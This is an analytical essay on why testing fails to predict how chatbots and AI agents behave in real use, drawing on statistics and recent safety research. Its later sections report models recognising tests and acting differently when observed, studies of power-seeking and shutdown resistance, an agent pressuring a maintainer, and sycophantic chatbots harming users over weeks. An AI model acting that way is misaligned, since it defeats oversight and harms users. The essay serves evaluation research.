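In 2009, the philosopher Morgan Luck described a puzzle he called the gamer's dilemma. Most people think it is acceptable to commit murder in a video game but not child sexual abuse, yet neither act harms a real person. Anyone who holds both opinions must therefore find a morally relevant difference between the two acts, accept virtual child abuse, or condemn virtual murder.

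Virtual murder and virtual abuse may differ in motive. Players usually kill in order to win, whereas someone who chose virtual abuse would presumably enjoy the abuse itself. But a game could award points for abuse, and that would hardly make it acceptable. Virtual abuse might also make real abuse more likely. That would be a good reason to treat it differently, but we would need evidence that it has this effect and that virtual murder does not have a similar one.

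The dilemma concerns what a player may choose to do. If the system introduces the abuse and the player stops reading at once, the player has chosen nothing and their motives are irrelevant. The moral question is then whether the developer has wronged the player. Virtual murder is also less innocent when the system introduces it. Someone who has opened a bakery with a dragon in a game, and whose character suddenly murders a customer, has a reasonable complaint, though a much less serious one than if the scene had involved child abuse.

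Stories that a player and a model write together are harder to judge because both may have contributed to the wrong. Suppose a player sets a scene in a school, the model adds something sexual, and the player types "continue". The player may have wanted the scene, or may have continued hoping it would end. A rule that bans whoever owns the story treats both cases the same. Latitude's later policy avoids this problem in private play by limiting the model instead of judging the player.

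Many people would reply that all this takes fiction too seriously, because the cabin boy does not exist and Karim can close the app. That is a good reply when an adult knows the story is invented and can leave or change it. It also explains why players resented the filter. One player, Mimi, told Wired that AI Dungeon had let her explore parts of her psyche she had never known existed.

But many of the disputed encounters are not fiction in the relevant sense. When Bram answers Ines with racist abuse, a real person reads a real insult, even if no one meant it. Someone may follow medical advice even when it comes from a ship's cook. The experiments on flattering replies showed that words can also change how people treat each other. And AI Dungeon's players really did lose privacy, even though its stories were invented.

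### Is a public release an experiment on its users?

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that a new technology can amount to an experiment on society. Miller and colleagues quote his definition, which counts a technology as experimental if people have too little operating experience with it to readily assess its social benefits and risks on that basis. Responsible experiments of this kind should follow four principles: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy, and justice. Miller and colleagues thought Tay clearly met the definition and that Microsoft had followed some of the principles but not others.

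Fortnite's Vader also fits the definition, and Epic itself used the word "experimental". On non-maleficence, Epic had filters and a quick remedy, but the filters failed within hours. The benefit was entertainment, which justifies only modest risks. Epic respected players' autonomy by requiring them to press a special button to talk to Vader and by asking for parents' consent, but a player could not control what a teammate provoked Vader into saying. Justice depends on whether the people who bear the risks also receive the benefits. Gay players heard the slur, while Epic gained experience and, as Game File suggested, possibly good publicity. AI Dungeon did worse on justice, because some players lost their accounts over flaws in data they had never seen.

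Respect for autonomy normally requires informed consent. Accepting the terms of service is poor evidence of consent in the moral sense, though companies may point out that every user has done so, and it can give them legal permission. Few people read the terms, and even a careful reader cannot learn from them about behaviour that the company itself does not expect. Walton defended reading private stories as a way to enforce Latitude's terms, yet players still felt betrayed. The terms also do not bind someone who never used the product, such as the software maintainer whom an agent pressured during the AISI tests.

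People can consent to an unknown risk, however. Volunteers for a drug trial accept that the drug may have effects nobody has seen, but their doctors must tell them that it is a trial, and they can leave. A companion app could do something similar by telling new users plainly that Bram might say things its makers had never tested, giving examples of how it had gone wrong before, and letting users stop or undo a scene. That would be enough for many adults, but not for Leo.

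Developers can object that they have no other way to learn, because a few hundred testers will not think of everything that millions of players try. Microsoft made a similar point after Tay. Techyes quotes Epic's Saxs Persson, who called Vader a "learning experience" and said that the company does its best on the first day but that being ready to fix problems quickly matters more. Epic Games' *All the big news and announcements from the State of Unreal 2025* (2025) announced that the company would share what it had learned, and the underlying technology, with people who build their own games inside Fortnite.

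A tester could have tried the cigarette question before the public did, because asking for a word with both an innocent and an offensive meaning is an old schoolyard trick. Some other problems probably do emerge only in public use, but an agent can learn from the public without showing it every mistake. Miller and colleagues argue that Microsoft's staff should have monitored Tay during its first day closely enough to stop offensive posts before anyone saw them, so that the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded. Tay posted about 100 times a minute on average, so ten people sharing the work would have had about six seconds for each post, enough to notice most racist ones.

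The same precaution would be much harder to justify for Bram. Tay's posts were meant for the public, whereas people tell a companion chatbot things they would not want an employee to read. A developer who wants to learn from private conversations would therefore need volunteers who know that someone is reading them.

Epic took a more gradual approach with its next release. Outlook Respawn's *Epic Launches AI Voice NPCs & Disney Shooter in Fortnite UEFN* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company gave creators a tool for making AI characters that can remember what players do. The rules forbid virtual romance and medical advice, and anyone who tries to get round the filters risks a permanent ban. According to The Verge, creators could experiment with the characters but could not publish them until the tool reached beta, and Epic had not set a date for that.

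## How many test conversations would be enough?

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and that a user sends Bram a message of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. Each position could hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible messages is

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470

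A user could send a chatbot more different one-paragraph messages than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80), and most conversations run to more than one paragraph. A developer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, so any test of a chatbot is a sample.

### Why the size of the space proves little

This number does not show that testing is hopeless. Almost all of the 10^470 sequences are gibberish that nobody will ever type. A large number of inputs is also not a problem in itself. A program that adds two 50-digit numbers has about 10^100 possible inputs, yet an engineer can show that it works for all of them by studying its method. And the accuracy of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. A poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for one of 3 million.

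A model may also behave similarly across similar inputs. If Bram responds well to a request for a soup recipe, the response will probably still be good when the user adds "please" or misspells "soup", so one test gives some evidence about many messages. It is harder to say how much. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers cannot assume this kind of continuity in software, which may respond quite differently to two nearly identical inputs.

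Language models can be just as uneven. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick anyone, and then estimated how often several small models would answer harmfully. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer about once in 5,000 attempts when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 45% of the time when asked how to spread such beliefs most "potently". That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, so a typical one would have made less difference. Still, a tester who tried only the original wording would probably have concluded that the model was safe on this subject.

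### What a clean record proves

Let *p* be the failure rate. A single conversation passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent conversations all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose that all *n* do pass. By convention, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

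*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because the natural logarithm ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on the true rate, which may be far lower or even zero. For an app with 10 million conversations a day, the limits are as follows.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
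|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

If a team runs 10,000 test conversations without a failure, the app could still fail 3,000 times on its first day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about 3 million clean tests. If people held these conversations at ten minutes each, the work would take 500,000 hours, or a year for about 250 people. Simulated users would be much faster, but to show that the app will average less than one failure a day, the team would need 30 million clean conversations, which is three days of the app's entire use. An app of any size would need three days' worth of clean conversations to meet this standard, because it takes 3*N* clean tests to show that a rate is below 1 in *N*.

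If one test fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. Bram's one threat in 50,000 test conversations suggested about 20 threats a day in an app with a million daily conversations, but it is also compatible with about 95 a day.

How many tests are enough depends on the behaviour. A developer might accept mild rudeness in one conversation in 10,000, and 30,000 tests without a rude reply would support the claim that the rate is no higher than that. Encouraging suicide at the same rate would be intolerable. It also matters who the failures happen to. If only 2% of the conversations in a random sample of 10,000 involve vulnerable users, the sample contains about 200 such conversations, and even if none of them contains a failure, the upper bound for those users is 3/200, or 1.5%. A developer concerned about that group has to test it separately.

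For one user, the question is how small risks add up. If Bram has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each turn, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 turns is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.095

or 9.5%. Someone who exchanges 20 messages a day with Bram reaches 1,000 turns in 50 days. After a year the chance is about 52%.

### Four assumptions, and how learning breaks one

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the tests are independent and represent real use, the testers notice every failure, and the system stays the same.

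Tests are often less independent than they look. A team that runs 100 scripts 100 times each has 10,000 conversations, but if Bram nearly always reacts to a given script in the same way, those conversations provide little more information than 100 tests would. The upper bound is then closer to 3% than to 0.03%. The scripts must also reflect the situations that arise in use, in the same proportions, and a developer can hardly know these before release.

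If the testers catch only a fraction *d* of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). If they miss half, 10,000 tests with no detected failures are compatible with 6,000 failures a day instead of 3,000. If they always miss a certain kind of failure, *d* is zero for that kind and no number of tests will help. For example, reviewers who saw only the text would probably pass Bram's bedtime remark to Leo every time.

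Learning breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli noted in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a changing failure rate makes the problem even harder. Testers must then estimate the rate separately for each point in the system's life, with the system put into a state typical of that point.

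Suppose that Bram fails in one conversation in a million with new users, but in one in 1,000 once it has stored notes from a hundred sessions with a user. Users with that much history account for 5% of conversations. A team that runs 10,000 tests with an empty memory has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. At 10 million conversations a day, these long-standing users would encounter 500,000 × 0.001 = 500 failures a day. The team's bound on the failure rate would be correct for new users but would not apply to the people who use Bram most.

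The team could also test Bram with long histories, but it would need a realistic sample, and the histories depend on what users will say and what Bram will write down about it. To show a rate below one in a million for each month of the first year, the team would need 36 million clean tests.

With online learning, the developer can only test each new version as it appears. Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar problem, a program that a programmer has just repaired. The repair may have introduced a new fault, possibly a worse one, and they saw no way to become confident that it had not except to run the program for a long time without a failure. At the pace of Cursor's Composer, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, 3 million tests per checkpoint would mean 167 complete tests every second. Successive checkpoints are much alike, so results from one are probably some evidence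 about the next. But to count that evidence, a developer would need to measure how similar two versions are in the respects that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to do this for software.

### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem decades before chatbots. Critical systems in civil aircraft usually had to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini report that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

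Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognizes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

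Chatbots are easier to test in two respects. Most of their failures are less serious than a plane crash, so a higher failure rate is acceptable, and a developer can run thousands of test conversations at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing would take just 16 days for a system that receives one input a month in use, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. But chatbots accumulate use much faster than aircraft. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years, while an app with 10 million conversations a day reaches 100 million in ten days.

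Littlewood and Strigini also asked what to expect after a period without failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about the system's reliability, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* after running for *t*₀ without a failure is

*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. So after 10,000 clean test conversations, there is a one in two chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean. An app with 10 million conversations a day reaches that number in 86 seconds, and its chance of a clean first day is about 0.1%.

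Most developers start with some opinion of their system, and one who has good reason to trust it can expect better odds. But most of the confidence then comes from that earlier belief and little from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who needs a system that will probably run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe, before the test begins, that the system will probably run that long.

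Finding and fixing failures during testing improves reliability, but by less and less. Littlewood and Strigini present data from a command and control system whose average time between failures was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 units after 74,364. Almost twelve times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable. Frequent faults show up early, while rarer ones take longer to find and fixing each one improves reliability less.

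A developer might hope to reach a very low rate by combining two safeguards. If Bram misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000 and a filter misses one in 1,000 of a standard set of bad replies, the combined rate is as low as one in a million only if Bram's bad replies are no harder to catch than those in the set. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and researchers ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. To prove that two safeguards rarely fail together, a developer would need about as many tests as to prove the combined rate directly.

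Littlewood and Strigini thought one solution was to design a system's surroundings so that nobody depends on the system being extremely reliable. They cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which a safety case could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure.

### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

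A test that only counts failures doesn't measure how close the model came to failing. Replies are partly random, so a question that gets a good answer on the first attempt could get a bad one on the thousandth. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models that had been through safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took only its most likely reply to each. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

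Each question therefore has its own probability of producing the behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict failures in many conversations from a small number of tests. They looked at how the highest probability grows as the set of questions gets larger.

Suppose that the riskiest question in 100 has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing a certain bad reply, and that the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The tenfold increase in questions has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be about 2.67 for 10,000 questions and 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest question in 100,000 would then produce the bad reply about once in 60 attempts, although the testers had never seen it happen.

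In general, if *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one question in *n* reaches, the method assumes that

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* are constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten riskiest questions in the test set, using a scale on which the relationship is a straight line, and then extend the line.

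They tried this on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 questions for each. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they reassure the developer. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest.

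Another of their experiments is closer to Bram's situation. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would seek power or resist being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. Forecasts are most useful when no instructions in the small test set made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases the average error was 0.14, modestly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

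Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Relying on ten questions makes a forecast sensitive to which questions are in the test set. They studied increases of at most a thousandfold in the number of questions. An app that had 10,000 test conversations and then 10 million a day would reach a thousandfold increase on its first day and 365,000-fold within a year. They expect the line to continue, but checking this would take millions to billions of questions. They also assume that the questions asked in use come from the same distribution as those in the test.

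In most of the misuse experiments, moreover, they did not measure how often the model gave harmful help in general. That would have meant sampling a great many replies, so they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick but misses every other way of expressing the same thing. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost of the broader measurement. They alter a model's activations so that it misbehaves often, collect its replies, and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful reply counts in proportion to

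(probability of the reply from the original model) / (probability from the altered model)

For example, suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful replies in 500 attempts, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate of harmful replies for the original model is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. Counting harmful replies in 500 attempts with the original model would most likely have found none.

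The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting, and it also worked for sycophancy. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tried it only on small models and single questions. They also used other language models as judges, which can make mistakes. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that when agents use tools, making failures common to measure them may itself be dangerous. Its alternative is to train agents so that developers can better forecast the agents' worst case from a small set of tasks.

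All of these methods require the developer to name the behaviour in advance. A team could estimate the probability that Bram will flatter or threaten a user, but could not have done so for Bram's cruelty in the role of a user's late father, because nobody had thought of it.

### Two impossibility arguments

Some researchers claim that testing can never be enough because mathematics rules out a guarantee of good behaviour. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, with the bad part given a small weight. Text that is more typical of the bad part increases that weight. If the bad part starts at odds of one to a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good, six sentences make the odds even and eight make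 them a hundred to one in favour of the bad part.

Their main theorem makes this precise. Let β be the least that each further sentence contributes on average, measured as a natural logarithm. Then some prompt of length

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part, where ε is how close "almost" has to be. From experiments with Llama models, the researchers suggest values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ln(1/α) = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences, even though the bad part started with a weight of only one in 500 million. Safety training that makes bad behaviour rarer therefore lengthens the necessary prompt only slowly.

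The theorem assumes that the weights are frozen, that the bad part behaves badly on average whatever the prompt, and that it remains distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes. Nobody has shown that a commercial model divides into good and bad parts in this way. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the parts from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the bad part. Prompts written by the copy made the ordinary model behave badly after about three sentences, which fits the theory but does not prove that the ordinary model contains such a part.

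Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a harmful prompt exists. It gives no failure rate for ordinary users, who may never write such a prompt. In a conversation, the model's own good replies also make further good behaviour more likely, so a user has to write more text to elicit harmful behaviour. Wolf and colleagues add that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model.

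The other argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs in general. It applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "never insults the user". No single procedure can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which works as follows for insults.

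A perfect insult checker, which could determine whether any given chatbot will ever insult a user, cannot exist. For any program and input, we could build a chatbot that runs the program on that input and insults the user when the program finishes, and not otherwise. Running the checker on this chatbot would then show whether the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

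Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given standard. That is correct, but a developer needs to check only one system. Rice's theorem does not rule out a correct decision about a particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes, and programmers routinely prove things about individual programs.

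Melo and colleagues concede that the problem is decidable for an ordinary neural network, which always finishes its calculation and accepts inputs of limited length, so one could in principle try every input. They argue that the problem may no longer be decidable when the network runs in a loop, as an agent does, because the loop might never end, but that a fixed limit on the number of steps makes it decidable again. They answer the objection that every real computer has finite memory by saying that checking one computer completely would take a much bigger one, which would need checking in turn. This argument is about how much computing power the check would need, and Rice's theorem does not strengthen it.

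Testing Bram on every input would mean sending it at least 10^470 messages, the number possible in a single short paragraph. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems so that a guarantee follows from the design, for example by checking each output against a rule and replacing any that fails. They add that the main difficulty is writing the rule. Bram's developers would need one that recognized every reply that is wrong for the person receiving it, including kinds of reply they had never imagined.

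## Why do good test results fail to carry over to real use?

The 3/*n* bound on a failure rate holds only if the test conversations resemble the real ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. It can raise the failure rate even if the system stays exactly the same. Suppose that Bram fails in one conversation in 10,000 with contented users and in one in 100 with distressed users. If 1% of the test conversations involve distress but 10% of the real ones do, the failure rates are

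In testing: 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

In use: 0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

The rate in use is more than five times the rate in testing. Running more tests with the same mix of users would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. A developer who knew the real mix of users could adjust the result, but tests also differ from use in ways that are harder to correct for.

### Real people ask worse questions

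A common way to test a chatbot's knowledge is to send it a complete, clearly worded exam question. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared this with people bringing the same questions to a chatbot. They put each of 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning to two models 50 times. They also paid people to answer the questions after chatting however they liked with one of the models.

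When the models had to answer with a single letter, as some public rankings require, their accuracy differed from that of the people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. The difference was 10 points when the models could answer in their own words. In that version of the test, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, but the gap was only 5 to 9 points among people using the two models.

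The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations in which a person gave the wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o, on its own, had answered correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o had given the person the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, so ignored advice can't explain most of the wrong answers. Often the person had asked a slightly different question or left out information that the problem required. People also sometimes helped the models by noticing mistakes in the models' reasoning.

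Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined how realistic these simulated users are. The same agent handled 165 customer service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, with 451 people and with 31 simulated users. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

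The simulated users made the agent's job easier. They tended to give all the details at once, and they rarely complained when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

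A simulation can also be wrong in ways that an average conceals. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks in which the agent had always failed with simulated users to tasks in which it had always succeeded. Its average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50% by design. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks like a good match. But on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. On the tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. (Some improvement there was likely, since a success rate of zero can only rise.)

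How closely the simulation matched real use also depended on the users' dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but only 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated the agent's success rate with the second group by more than 10 points.

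None of these shoppers was in distress, and people in distress may be harder to simulate. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for conversations about mental health, acknowledges that it is unclear what simulated users should be compared with to judge whether they are realistic. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people write to chatbots much more directly. The same doubt applies to Lu and colleagues' experiments on drift.

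### Testing one reply at a time

Suppose a woman tells Bram every evening about a quarrel with her best friend, and Bram always replies that her feelings make sense. After two months, she has stopped speaking to the friend, although a reviewer would pass any one of Bram's replies.

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, argue that harm of this kind builds up over weeks or months and that tests of single replies cannot detect it. They add that training has the same limitation, because raters judge replies one at a time. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* compares the process to a slow computer intrusion in which the attacker keeps each step too small to notice.

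Ifländer and colleagues present an argument and a classification of harms, but no measurements of their own. Some of their evidence also concerns a different problem. They cite the chat logs in which chatbots encouraged violence, but a reviewer would have objected to any one of those replies on its own. A tester can find a bad reply that comes late by continuing the conversation, but if every reply is acceptable, the tester would have to measure what happens to the person. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) comes closer to the case of Bram and the quarrel. It found that harm from a companion chatbot came mostly from supportive replies that mirrored the user's feelings, not from hostile ones.

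The evidence is better on bad replies that come late in a conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 conversations about people who intended to treat a medical problem themselves.

| Reply | Share that was unsafe |
|---|---|
| First | 26.4% |
| Second | 63.0% |
| Third | 53.1% |
| At least one of the three | 71.6% |

Testing only the first reply would have found a problem in about a quarter of the conversations, although nearly three quarters contained one. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later became unsafe.

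Some failures appear only after several turns of conversation. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 50 psychiatric patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with three chatbots. They ended each conversation as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary, most often by promising that everything would be fine. On average, this happened after 9.21 turns when the patient followed a fixed plan and after 4.64 when the patient adapted to the chatbot's replies. The researchers designed the patients to apply pressure, so these figures do not show how soon a chatbot would cross a boundary with an ordinary user.

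*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of what the user does in it. Clinicians wrote 106 situations involving teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager in conversations with 18 chatbots. When a chatbot refused something or suggested getting help, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. The copies were identical up to that point, so any later difference between them came from the teenager's response or from chance.

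The chatbots failed more often when the teenager pushed back against a refusal. The failure rate rose by 11.8 percentage points for offering a mental health diagnosis and by 11.9 for helping with substance misuse. When the teenager turned down help from other people, the failure rate for emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. Simulated users as cooperative as those Zhou and colleagues studied would seldom have pushed back, so a test that relied on them could have missed much of the increase in failures.

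Long conversations do not always become less safe. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested conversations in which some users gave a harmless reason for their request, and the models' safety scores stayed stable from turn to turn. A developer with limited time may therefore learn more from a short conversation with a stubborn user than from a long one with an agreeable one.

### Models that recognize a test

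Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test conversations often look artificial. If Bram's model recognizes them as tests, it may behave better than it would with a user, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake.

To measure this ability, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure the model's performance. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test, so four out of five gives 0.8.

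The researchers then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test has a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. Researchers can find a lower limit by looking for remarks about being tested in the reasoning a model writes before it replies. Li and colleagues report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers can produce evaluation awareness without intending to. Li and colleagues cite evidence that OpenAI's o3 began to reason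 about how it was being evaluated during training meant only to improve its abilities.

Models' awareness of being tested has already affected at least one safety assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

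The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found small effects. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models and found a gap in compliance of more than 1% in only five. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that awareness expressed in a model's reasoning had little effect on its behaviour.

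These results may be compatible. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that a model may behave more safely because of what it learned about tests in training, even if it never mentions them. Researchers might compare conversations where a model remarks on being tested with those where it does not. If the model recognized the test in both, they will find little difference in how it behaves, although it might behave differently with users.

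Researchers can study how a model recognizes tests without saying so by training it to leave a visible sign. They have trained one model to add type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, only when it takes a task to be a test. They can then tell from its code when it has recognized one. But because they trained this model to behave differently in tests, they can't use it to learn how often other models do.

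A model that recognizes tests could leave its developer with much less evidence about ordinary use. Suppose Bram's model recognizes 80% of 10,000 test conversations as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 2,000 provide evidence about ordinary use, and if none of them has failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15% instead of 0.03%.

### Results that expire

A test result applies to the version tested, and a newer version is not necessarily better. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) asked 22 ChatGPT models whether people in 45 medical cases needed emergency care, other professional care or only self-care. The most accurate model was right 74% of the time, and newer models showed no overall improvement.

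The product can also change while the model stays the same. Mock and colleagues ran their conversations a second time with a system prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first. The failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Both figures are high partly because a chatbot failed a situation if it failed any version of it, and situations had about nine versions on average. Failures involving emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A developer who edits a system prompt therefore cannot estimate the new results from the old ones and has to run the tests again.

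Test results for a learning agent can become outdated for all users at once, after an online update, or for each user separately, as the agent's stored notes accumulate. A test of Shao and colleagues' customer service agent at round 50 would have been accurate at the time but misleading soon after round 60.

Users change as well. Suppose that Bram fails in one conversation in 10,000, and that someone posts a phrase online that makes Bram abusive half the time. If people use the phrase in 1% of conversations, it adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the failure rate. Bram now fails in about one conversation in 200, about 50 times the original rate, even though Bram itself has not changed. Users can also change without any hostile intent. For example, a user who has come to trust Bram may ask for medical advice that she would not have asked for in the first week.

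A test can become less reliable once its questions are public. Developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and those models may score well because the answers were in their training data. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as their agent partly because it was older than the test.

### Which tests predict best?

Tests can still be informative, particularly for comparing models. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scored models on single requests and on longer conversations. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.73, so the single-request scores gave a fair idea of which models would do well in longer conversations. Some models still changed rank, with GLM-4-32B rising from sixth to first and DeepSeek-V2-Lite falling from third to eighth.

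A failure in a test is also more informative than a success. If Bram threatens a tester, the developer knows that Bram can make threats, even if the tester behaved unlike any real user. A polite answer to the same tester reveals much less about how Bram will treat other people.

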